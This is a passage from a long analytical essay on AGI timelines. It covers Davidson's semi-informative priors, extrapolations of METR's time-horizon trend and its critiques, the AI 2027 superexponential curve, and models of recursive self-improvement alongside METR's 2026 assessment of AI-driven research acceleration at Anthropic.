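| 1/100 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 6.3% |

If computation grows a hundredfold, each of the next three years counts as about seven normal years, compared with three for an average year before 2020. That is why the last column is so much higher. The assumption about growth since GPT-3 matters much less, because it changes only the number of past failures. These figures depend on assuming that more computation brings AGI closer at a roughly steady rate. Someone who thinks a crucial idea is missing has no reason to accept that. And if growth in research and computation slowed sharply, the next three years would no longer count for more than ordinary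 calendar years.

### Davidson's forecast for 2036

Davidson gave each of the three definitions a starting weight, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. This moved weight from definitions that had implied a high chance of AGI by 2020 to alternatives that had implied a low chance.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
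| First-trial probability, per calendar year | 1/1000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% on 2000 | 20% on 1956, 80% on 2000 |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on research effort | 30% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **Chance of AGI by 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
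| **Chance of AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

He set the weights by intuition and regarded the low and high cases as quite extreme, because each combines several cautious or several bold choices.

These forecasts covered the sixteen years from the end of 2020. Davidson also calculated that the central estimate would fall from 8.0% to 4.6% if 2025 passed without AGI. Spread evenly over the eleven years to 2036, 4.6% is about 1.3% for any three years. The high estimate of 18%, spread evenly over its original sixteen years, is about 3.4% for any three.

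### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

The method treats progress towards AGI as a series of trials, each with the same chance of success. Under a copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter called this "obvious nonsense". He argued that the earliest attempts at any invention have practically no chance, and that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. He didn't think a "first trial" had a clear meaning, let alone a probability that we could use to estimate the chances of later trials.

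Another commenter answered with the example of Thomas Edison, who tested thousands of materials for the filament of his light bulb until one worked. Each test was much like a lottery ticket. The critic replied that those tests were only the last stage of the light bulb's development. Inventors in ancient Greece could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light, and by Edison's time there were already dozens of working designs. A constant chance of success per attempt might therefore describe Edison's tests but not the whole history of the light bulb.

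The critic is right about the early years. The explainer's reply was that Davidson had relaxed the assumption and found that it made little difference, and Davidson's report does contain such a test. He modelled AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order, and kept the chance of success within the first century the same. The yearly chance then starts close to zero, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After about fifty years of research, it is within a factor of two of the simple model's yearly chance. One can therefore choose a first-trial probability to match a judgement about a longer period, such as a 25% chance within a century, and use it to spread that judgement over time, without claiming that it describes what anyone could have achieved in 1956.

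This answers the complaint about the first trial but only part of the complaint about prerequisites. The two models agree because neither includes any information about how many steps remain, so both are compatible with only one being left. Someone who knew that several hard, unrelated steps remained should assign AGI a much lower probability. Davidson calculated that even Laplace's generous rule, which gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, gives only 0.8% if three independent steps each remain unsolved after 64 years of effort. Someone who knew that nearly all the prerequisites were in place should assign a much higher probability than either model does. We can't tell which situation we are in from the absence of AGI alone, just as someone who ignored the prototypes would have seen little difference between 1700 and 1875 in the absence of a good light bulb.

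### What the prior leaves to other evidence

A prior near 1% would make it fairly easy to rule out an early arrival. If the fallback probability were 0.8%, someone with an argument that put the chance at 0.1% would have an overall estimate below 1% however little they trusted the argument. With a fallback of 4%, they would need about 77% confidence in the argument to get below 1%, compared with 94% for a fallback of 15%. These figures apply only to when AGI arrives, not to how fast change follows.

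The case against ruling out an early transition therefore rests mainly on the growth of research and computation and on what AI systems can do now, because uncertainty about the date isn't enough by itself. Davidson deliberately left current capabilities out of his estimate. In 2021 he thought they should lower the estimate for the next few years, because the systems of the time were nowhere near able to run a company or conduct scientific research. Whether they should still lower it depends on what the systems of 2026 can do.

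Suppose the present state of AI is twenty times as likely if AGI arrives by the end of 2029 as if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, that evidence would raise a prior of 0.8% to about 14%, and a prior of 4% to about 45%. Raising a prior of 4% to 99% would take evidence about 2,400 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't.

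## How far do capability trends narrow the date?

A prior based on seventy years without AGI leaves out what AI systems can do now. Forecasters usually bring that in by extending a trend, which takes a current level, a growth rate and a finish line. If AI's ability stands at level H, doubles every D months and has to reach level F, the wait is

D × log₂(F / H) months

where the logarithm counts the doublings still to come.

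The trend that forecasters use most comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes to do the task.

### How METR measures a time horizon

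METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

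A two-hour horizon therefore describes how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

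The method needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it completes, and by early 2026 METR was running out of hard ones. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of the previous months might be a statistical artefact. In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

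*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, gives METR's newer results on an extended set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, or 40 hours. The 40 hours is a rough figure because the new tasks' lengths are estimates.

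### One trend, many dates

The estimated growth rate depends on which years are fitted. METR (2026) found a doubling time of 196 days over the whole series since 2019, but 89 days for models since 2024. METR made the 89-day fit in January, before it corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. Faisal relays a rate from November of one doubling every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

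The table starts from 40 hours at the end of November 2026 and extends each rate in a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart. A work-year is 2,000 hours.

| Finish line | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One work-year | 5.6 | April 2028 | August 2028 | December 2029 |
| Ten work-years | 9.0 | February 2029 | August 2029 | September 2031 |
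| A hundred work-years | 12.3 | November 2029 | August 2030 | July 2033 |

One data series fits dates from the spring of 2028 to the summer of 2033. Six of the nine dates fall before the end of 2029, but that doesn't mean a date that early has a two-thirds probability, because there are no grounds for weighting the nine equally.

The starting level matters less than the other two inputs. A work-year is about seven doublings from 16 hours, the highest level that METR trusted on its old tasks. Those doublings would take 20 months at the fastest rate, 28 months at a doubling time of four months, and 45 months at the slowest rate. Reaching ten work-years would take about 30 months at the fastest rate and about 66 months at the slowest.

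ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size moves the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test one bias that might affect the growth rate. If stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart shows.

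If the trend continues, the horizon at the end of 2029 will be just over one work-year at the slowest rate, about 25 work-years at the middle rate, and about 130 at the fastest. Anyone who accepts the trend but rules out a rapid transition by then has to believe either that AI with a horizon of 25 work-years would still fall short of experts, or that growth will soon slow a good deal.

### The unknown finish line

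Ord objected in July 2026 that even if METR's trend continued perfectly, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI. A work-year is only a round number. METR counts a task as long only if people can't trivially split it into independent pieces, and much expert work may split well enough for AI with a horizon of a few months to take it over. But building a new field of research may take decades of connected effort. The required horizon could therefore be longer or shorter than any in the table, which widens the distribution of arrival dates in both directions.

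The date also depends on the success rate required. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, noted that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%. The difference is about two and a half doublings, so requiring 80% adds between 7 and 16 months to every date in the table.

METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. If GPT-5's success curve keeps its shape up to 99%, its 99% horizon is about half a minute, roughly eight doublings below its 50% horizon. At the middle growth rate, the 99% horizon would then reach one work-year in early 2031, compared with August 2028 for the 50% horizon. Requiring 99% success is severe, since human experts don't complete 99% of their year-long projects.

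Ord also doubts that the current benchmarks are the last ones. AI systems keep going from weak scores on a benchmark to nearly perfect ones, after which researchers build a harder test. We can't tell from this history whether there is one more layer of ability to master or ten. Ord gives the example of mathematicians, who until the twentieth century spent something like half their time on numerical calculation. Calculators took over that work, software later took over algebra, and mathematicians moved on to other parts of the job.

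*Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay from 2025, gives another example of how little scores on one test help predict scores on the next. In 2013 a forecaster could have used past speech recognition scores to estimate those of 2015, but could not have anticipated that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

METR may already have found such a layer in its November tests. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes two tests that depend on judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Ord suggests such weaknesses arise because AI companies made rapid gains in mathematics and coding by letting models try a problem many times and rewarding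 the answers that passed a check, while most other work has no quick check. For example, an AI learning to run a profitable café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

Additional layers push the median later and widen the distribution. Like missing discoveries that nobody can count, they don't remove the early tail as long as "one more" is a credible answer to how many remain. Some layers may also not last long. A year ago METR rated the best models "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and it now rates some newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Two ratings are too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work that is hard to check to remain difficult to establish. There is therefore no doubling time to put into the formula for what may be the decisive abilities.

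### Can computing power keep growing?

Ord's third objection is that the inputs behind the trend can't keep growing at their present pace. Part of the growth in AI's computing power came from companies spending more and switching existing chip production to AI. Neither can go on indefinitely, and new factories take years to build, so each tenfold increase may take longer than the last. The supply of human writing is also limited, since a year of new books and papers adds little to what models have already learned from.

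*METR Time Horizons*, an essay published after METR's January update, predicts more specifically that growth in the time horizon will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, the training by trial and reward that Ord describes, takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. Companies could increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing power while its share was small, but once the share is large, it can grow only about as fast as the total. The horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and at a rate of tenfold a year in early 2026. The essay still infers a median of three years to AGI.

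The November rate is also about tenfold a year, so there is no clear slowdown yet on METR's tasks. But a slowdown that began this autumn would barely change a rate fitted over several years.

Suppose the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months until the end of 2027, and the doubling time then returns to 196 days. The horizon would reach a work-year in February 2029 instead of August 2028, and ten work-years in November 2030 instead of August 2029. Such a slowdown delays the most distant finish lines most. It makes the median date later and lengthens the late tail, but doesn't change the chance that AI reaches the finish line before growth slows. The doubling time would have to rise to 200 days immediately to keep the horizon below a work-year until the end of 2029.

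AI could counteract a slowdown by contributing to research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tried to measure this effect at one company.

### The curve behind *AI 2027*

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* did not extend a straight line. Their model included a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one is 10% shorter. Then all future doublings, however many there are, fit into

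3.6 / 0.1 = 36 months

and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. On such a curve the choice of finish line hardly matters, because a work-year arrives in April 2028 and a hundred work-years only ten months later. If each doubling is instead 10% *longer* than the last, a hundred work-years takes until the summer of 2033. As Mowshowitz points out, small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can make dramatic differences to dates.

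A sensible argument suggests that AI time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. An AI that matched experts at everything could finish any task they can, however long, so its horizon would have no upper limit, and an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity. But the argument doesn't show when the faster growth would begin or how sharply it would accelerate, and the forecast date depends largely on those two assumptions.

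The data don't settle whether the trend is exponential or superexponential. METR compared several curves for models released between 2019 and March 2025, and found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Doubling times have since become shorter, which is consistent with a superexponential curve but also with a single increase in the growth rate in 2024.

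The *AI 2027* curve was too fast, but by months rather than years. It reached a four-hour horizon at 80% success by the end of 2025, and METR's chart reached that level in early 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success had earlier seemed to refute the curve, and one commenter in tdo's thread called it strong evidence against the *AI 2027* model.

Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), makes a more serious criticism, which also applies to straight extrapolations. He argues that all these curves describe benchmark tasks and greatly overestimate the real work that AI can do, by more than a hundredfold for the original *AI 2027* scenario. He also credits the scenario's forecasters with warning that such a gap might exist, and notes that they have since updated their forecasts. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*,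 quotes the forecasters' view that METR's is "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". They may well be right, but the best available benchmark can still be a poor guide to real work.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR acknowledges that its tasks are tidier than most jobs. A computer can score them, they involve no other people or AI agents, and few penalize a single mistake. The people METR times also start each task without background knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours but might take someone who knew the project much less. Agents scored substantially lower when METR's researchers judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

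Witkin concludes that the benchmark is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people. *The latest AI scaling graph*, an essay from May 2025, rejects human completion time altogether as a measure of difficulty. ErnestScribbler's results partly address the complaint about the sample, because errors in the human times affected the horizon's level far more than its growth rate. Neither those results nor METR's finding that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates can show whether growth on tidy tasks carries over to messy ones. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is almost seven doublings behind, or two years at the middle rate.

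Cost is another difference. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 test of six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, and each further 1% reduction cost them roughly $2,500. The agents could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while two older models achieved none. At least one agent matched human value for money at a budget of about $3,300, but none did at larger budgets.

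The most direct evidence on real work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

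Naam uses this data and similar figures from Google to estimate horizons at 80% success. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates that extend METR's chart to the newest models are 33 and 41 times longer. A constant 33-fold gap would delay a forecast by five doublings, or 18 months at the middle rate. Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict.

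His claim may be correct and OpenAI's rapid gains real. A logistic curve like METR's, drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, which is a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. If these curves are right, agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. But each curve is based on only two success rates, and the 80% horizons are especially uncertain because 80% is far outside the range of those rates. Researchers may also assign harder tasks as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

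If the 50% horizon on real research tasks keeps doubling every five months, it reaches a work-year in November 2030. If it instead doubles every 3.6 months, as on METR's benchmark, it reaches a work-year in September 2029.

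## Could AI doing AI research make the transition sudden?

Extending the time horizon trend assumes that its past growth rate will continue, but the rate could rise if AI does more and more of the research that produces better AI. This feedback is called recursive self-improvement, and if it is strong enough to keep progress accelerating, the result is called an intelligence explosion. Better AI speeds up research, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, so an explosion might not happen. The mathematician I. J. Good was more confident, writing in 1965 that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

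### The feedback model

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model economists use for innovation in general. In this case, S is the level of AI software, which doubles when the computing power needed for a given ability halves. The speed of discovery depends on research effort raised to the power λ, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as S rises.

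Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets twice as many of them run, so research effort grows in proportion to S, and

proportional growth rate of S = k × S^(λ−β)

where k is a constant. Each time S doubles, research gets 2^λ times faster and the next doubling gets 2^β times harder. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so that λ−β is 0.2, research goes twice as fast and the next doubling is 1.74 times as hard. It therefore takes 0.87 times as long as the last one. The whole endless series takes

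1 + 0.87 + 0.87² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 7.7

times as long as the first doubling. If the two values are swapped, λ−β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, and progress gradually slows.

Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast AI software has been improving. The estimates range from about threefold a year, which means doubling every 7.6 months, to tenfold a year, which means doubling every 3.6 months. The table applies the formula for three years, starting from each rate.

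| λ−β | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Gain in three years, first doubling 7.6 months | Gain in three years, first doubling 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.15 times | 14-fold | 94-fold |
| 0 | the same | 27-fold | 1,000-fold |
| +0.2 | 0.87 times | about 120-fold | infinite after 28 months |

Even if the sign is positive, a transition might not happen by the end of 2029, because the accelerating series would take almost five years to finish from the slower start. A transition could still happen by then if the sign is negative, since nobody knows how much better the software has to get, and a 94-fold gain might be enough.

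Some limit would end the accelerating case, because nothing real becomes infinite. For example, software that already runs at 50% of its maximum possible efficiency can only improve by a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues also expect "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until another part limits progress. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only about doubles. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds a delay to the feedback, because a better model speeds up research only after its developers have trained it and put it to work. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Anthropic intends to lengthen this delay slightly by waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to make later models more capable. The post points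 out that nobody outside the company can verify the wait.

These limits rule out infinite improvement, but not an explosion large enough to matter. With λ−β at 0.2, a thousandfold improvement takes less than six times as long as the first doubling, compared with ten times if every doubling took equally long. A ceiling on software prevents a rapid transition only if it is below the level the transition requires.

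### Does research outrun the difficulty?

Nobody has observed a fully automated AI laboratory, but past growth gives a rough estimate of the ratio λ/β. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues take both to be threefold a year, which makes the ratio 1 and λ−β zero, on the line between acceleration and slowdown. If software has improved tenfold a year with the same growth in effort, the ratio is about 2.1, well into acceleration. If software has improved threefold a year while effort grew fivefold, the ratio is about 0.7.

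The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed to test ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. If labour and experiments contribute equally and only labour grows, automation supplies half of the expected boost, so the ratio of 1 falls to 0.5. With β at 1, each doubling would then take 1.4 times as long as the last. The more favourable ratio of 2.1 falls to 1.05, so the feedback would barely accelerate.

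The limit would be tighter still if extra labour were nearly useless without extra experiments. Researchers have tried to estimate how well labour can replace experiments, but the results are inconclusive. The stock of chips isn't fixed, though, since companies can use the revenue from better AI to buy more. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. AI might also choose experiments better than people do, or learn more from small ones.

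With plausible inputs, the sign could therefore be positive or negative. Someone who gives a 30% chance that AI will do all AI research by the end of 2028 can put the chance of a rapid transition by this route below 1% only if they are about 97% sure that the feedback would then fizzle out too early to carry AI past human experts. To be 99% confident of a transition by this route, they would have to be at least 99% sure both that AI research will be automated by then and that the feedback would carry AI past human experts in time. The estimates of λ and β can't justify either level of confidence.

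### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, provides the most direct evidence of how strong the feedback is today. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and training efficiency, staff surveys and records of code, and allowed about 15 interviews. In a few cases it withheld information it considered too sensitive.

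The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Based on this and its other evidence, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

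According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the present acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. It implies that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI helps mostly by assisting researchers and has made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

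Much depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic estimated 1.7 in its Haiku 5.5 documentation, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models. Mowshowitz, who finds the acceleration unsurprising, concedes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. The assessment also covers only one company, so it can't show that the whole industry has sped up as much.

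A jump in the growth rate can have other causes. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI capability had already accelerated in 2024, at about the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Such an advance can raise the pace once without starting a feedback loop. METR notes that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow and that the index focuses on tasks whose answers are easy to check, in a list of limitations that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR also lists reasons why 1.9 could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

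Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public must therefore rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. This affects the 80% figure more than the 1.9 figure, because the redactions include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments. METR also concluded that a risk report Anthropic published in August had understated the acceleration.

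Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's own analysis of its pace. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that doubles the pace at which capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company has since declared this threshold met, in a stock market filing on 10 November. Anthropic based the declaration on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. Its newest released model does not meet the threshold, according to that model's documentation, which is dated the day before the filing.

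### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that a doubled pace implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers themselves, perhaps tenfold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Her argument has three steps. The first separates software from computing power. AI capability grows with "effective compute", which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose the two had been growing equally fast, each contributing one unit of progress a year. If computation still contributes one unit, doubling the yearly total from two to four requires software to contribute three, triple its previous rate. If software had previously been growing twice as fast as computation, it would have to speed up by a factor of 2.5. Cotra uses a range of 2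 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration.

The second step accounts for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the pace of software progress rises with the square root of labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, about ten times as much labour is needed.

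A tenfold speed-up in this sense means that researchers do ten working days' worth of thinking, reading, writing and meeting in each calendar day. It is worth much more than a tenfold increase in staff, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the first two steps. The next table repeats them with other values, still assuming that software and computation had been growing equally fast. It leaves out the third step, which would raise every entry.

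| Overall pace due to AI, compared with before | Labour counts for two thirds | Labour counts for half | Labour counts for a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 2-fold | 2.6-fold | 4-fold |
| 1.7 times | 4-fold | 6-fold | 14-fold |
| 2 times | 5-fold | 9-fold | 27-fold |
| 3 times | 11-fold | 25-fold | 125-fold |

METR's range for the overall pace covers every row of the table, and the implied speed-up ranges from 2-fold to 125-fold. One estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues puts researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing models, which would favour the last column if companies divide their spending efficiently. But a 27-fold speed-up is hard to believe when AI still works mainly as an assistant. If the calculation gives that figure, AI may have contributed less to the acceleration than METR thinks.

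Direct evidence of how much AI speeds up researchers is poor. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with their best internal model, close to Cotra's figure. METR called these answers very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and a gain for individuals doesn't produce an equal gain for the company. In April, staff had reported a fourfold gain from Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even that very unlikely, if it meant that the company would be just as happy to have no AI and get four hours of work from each employee for every hour they work now.

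Other estimates are lower still, though they concern earlier models or other workers. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from an eightfold rise in merged code that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter of 2026. Some of his colleagues disagreed. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about AI tools, the median answers were a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work and a threefold gain in speed. Such self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds people up. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which AI tools made 16 experienced programmers 19% slower across 246 tasks, although they believed they had become 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, which were much weaker than today's, so it is better evidence about self-reports than about the current effect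 of AI.

Cotra concludes that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but she calls this a naive extrapolation. Under her own assumptions, speeding up overall progress requires much larger gains in labour productivity. For the overall pace to quadruple instead of double, software progress has to become seven times as fast as before, and labour 49 times as productive instead of nine. Such gains may still be possible, since AI labour can expand far more quickly than a human workforce. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

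### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to answer this in September, two months before METR's assessment. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no further growth in staff or computing power. Using the ratio of 1 and Epoch's index, they calculated that this would require each point on the index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

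They then estimated the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If productivity had since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff claimed, the gain would be about 9% per point. They thought the fourfold claim was very likely too high, in which case the shortfall is larger.

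Both numbers are uncertain. If AI software has been improving tenfold a year rather than threefold, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points and none from the first eight, the recent figure would be about 19% per point. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect to grow, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

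The latest self-reports don't clearly meet the 15% threshold. According to The Indian Express, the reported 12-fold gain was double what staff had claimed a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Even taken at face value, a doubling meets the threshold only if the newer models score fewer than five points higher. Scores on Anthropic's index used to rise about 15 points a year and now rise nearly twice as fast, so a five-point gain takes about two months.

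METR's finding of a doubled pace doesn't contradict this result. Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself still amplifies whatever growth in staff and chips there is. At 9% per point, it has three fifths of the strength it needs. Each unit of software progress then leads to another 0.6 units, those lead to 0.36 more, and the total approaches

1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

units. Progress would speed up by about that factor and then settle at the new rate for as long as the growth in staff and chips continued. One year at double speed looks much the same whether the pace is about to level off or keep climbing. To tell the two apart, one would have to see whether it goes on rising while staff and computing power grow no faster than before.

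METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment, and it was not confident in its conclusion. Anthropic redacted the details here too.

### Is AI research mostly coding?

A strong feedback loop might also improve only the abilities that are easy to test. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as making training code run faster, from the "broad" ones that matter to the rest of the economy. AI could rapidly improve its own narrow capabilities while its broad ones improve at an ordinary pace. They think this is more likely in the near term than rapid improvement in both, although a narrow system might discover a method, such as a way to learn from very little data, that quickly improves all its other capabilities.

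Ramez Naam estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on 16-minute tasks, which supports the more cautious reading and is hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up. Researchers can do ten days' work in one only if no more than a tenth of their old work still proceeds at its old speed, including meetings, waiting for experiments and correcting the AI. Yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed most four- to eight-hour tasks without help. Researchers may be able to repair failed attempts very quickly, or Anthropic's unreleased models may be well ahead, but if neither is true, tenfold is too high.

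Toby Ord doubts that slow coding is what holds AI research back. In a July 2026 interview, he said recursive self-improvement would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he found one credible. He contrasted the gradual process now under way, in which thousands of researchers hand over coding first and other tasks later, with an older picture of a single program that rewrites itself and reaches superintelligence before anyone can intervene. Besides coding, researchers decide which experiments are worth running, notice which conceptual problems matter and occasionally invent a new architecture. Ord thinks a lot depends on whether progress comes mostly from many small, testable improvements, which current systems may be able to make, or from rare new ideas, which he had not yet seen them produce. Even if AI could do all of this, progress might level off as the problems got harder.

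The evidence since July doesn't rule out his view. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Dario Amodei wrote in an essay on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor, but that "it may be capable of it in the near future". In August 2025, experts surveyed by METR gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and superforecasters, who have excellent forecasting records, gave 8%. A threefold pace is now at the upper end of METR's range for one company in October 2026, although on a different measure.

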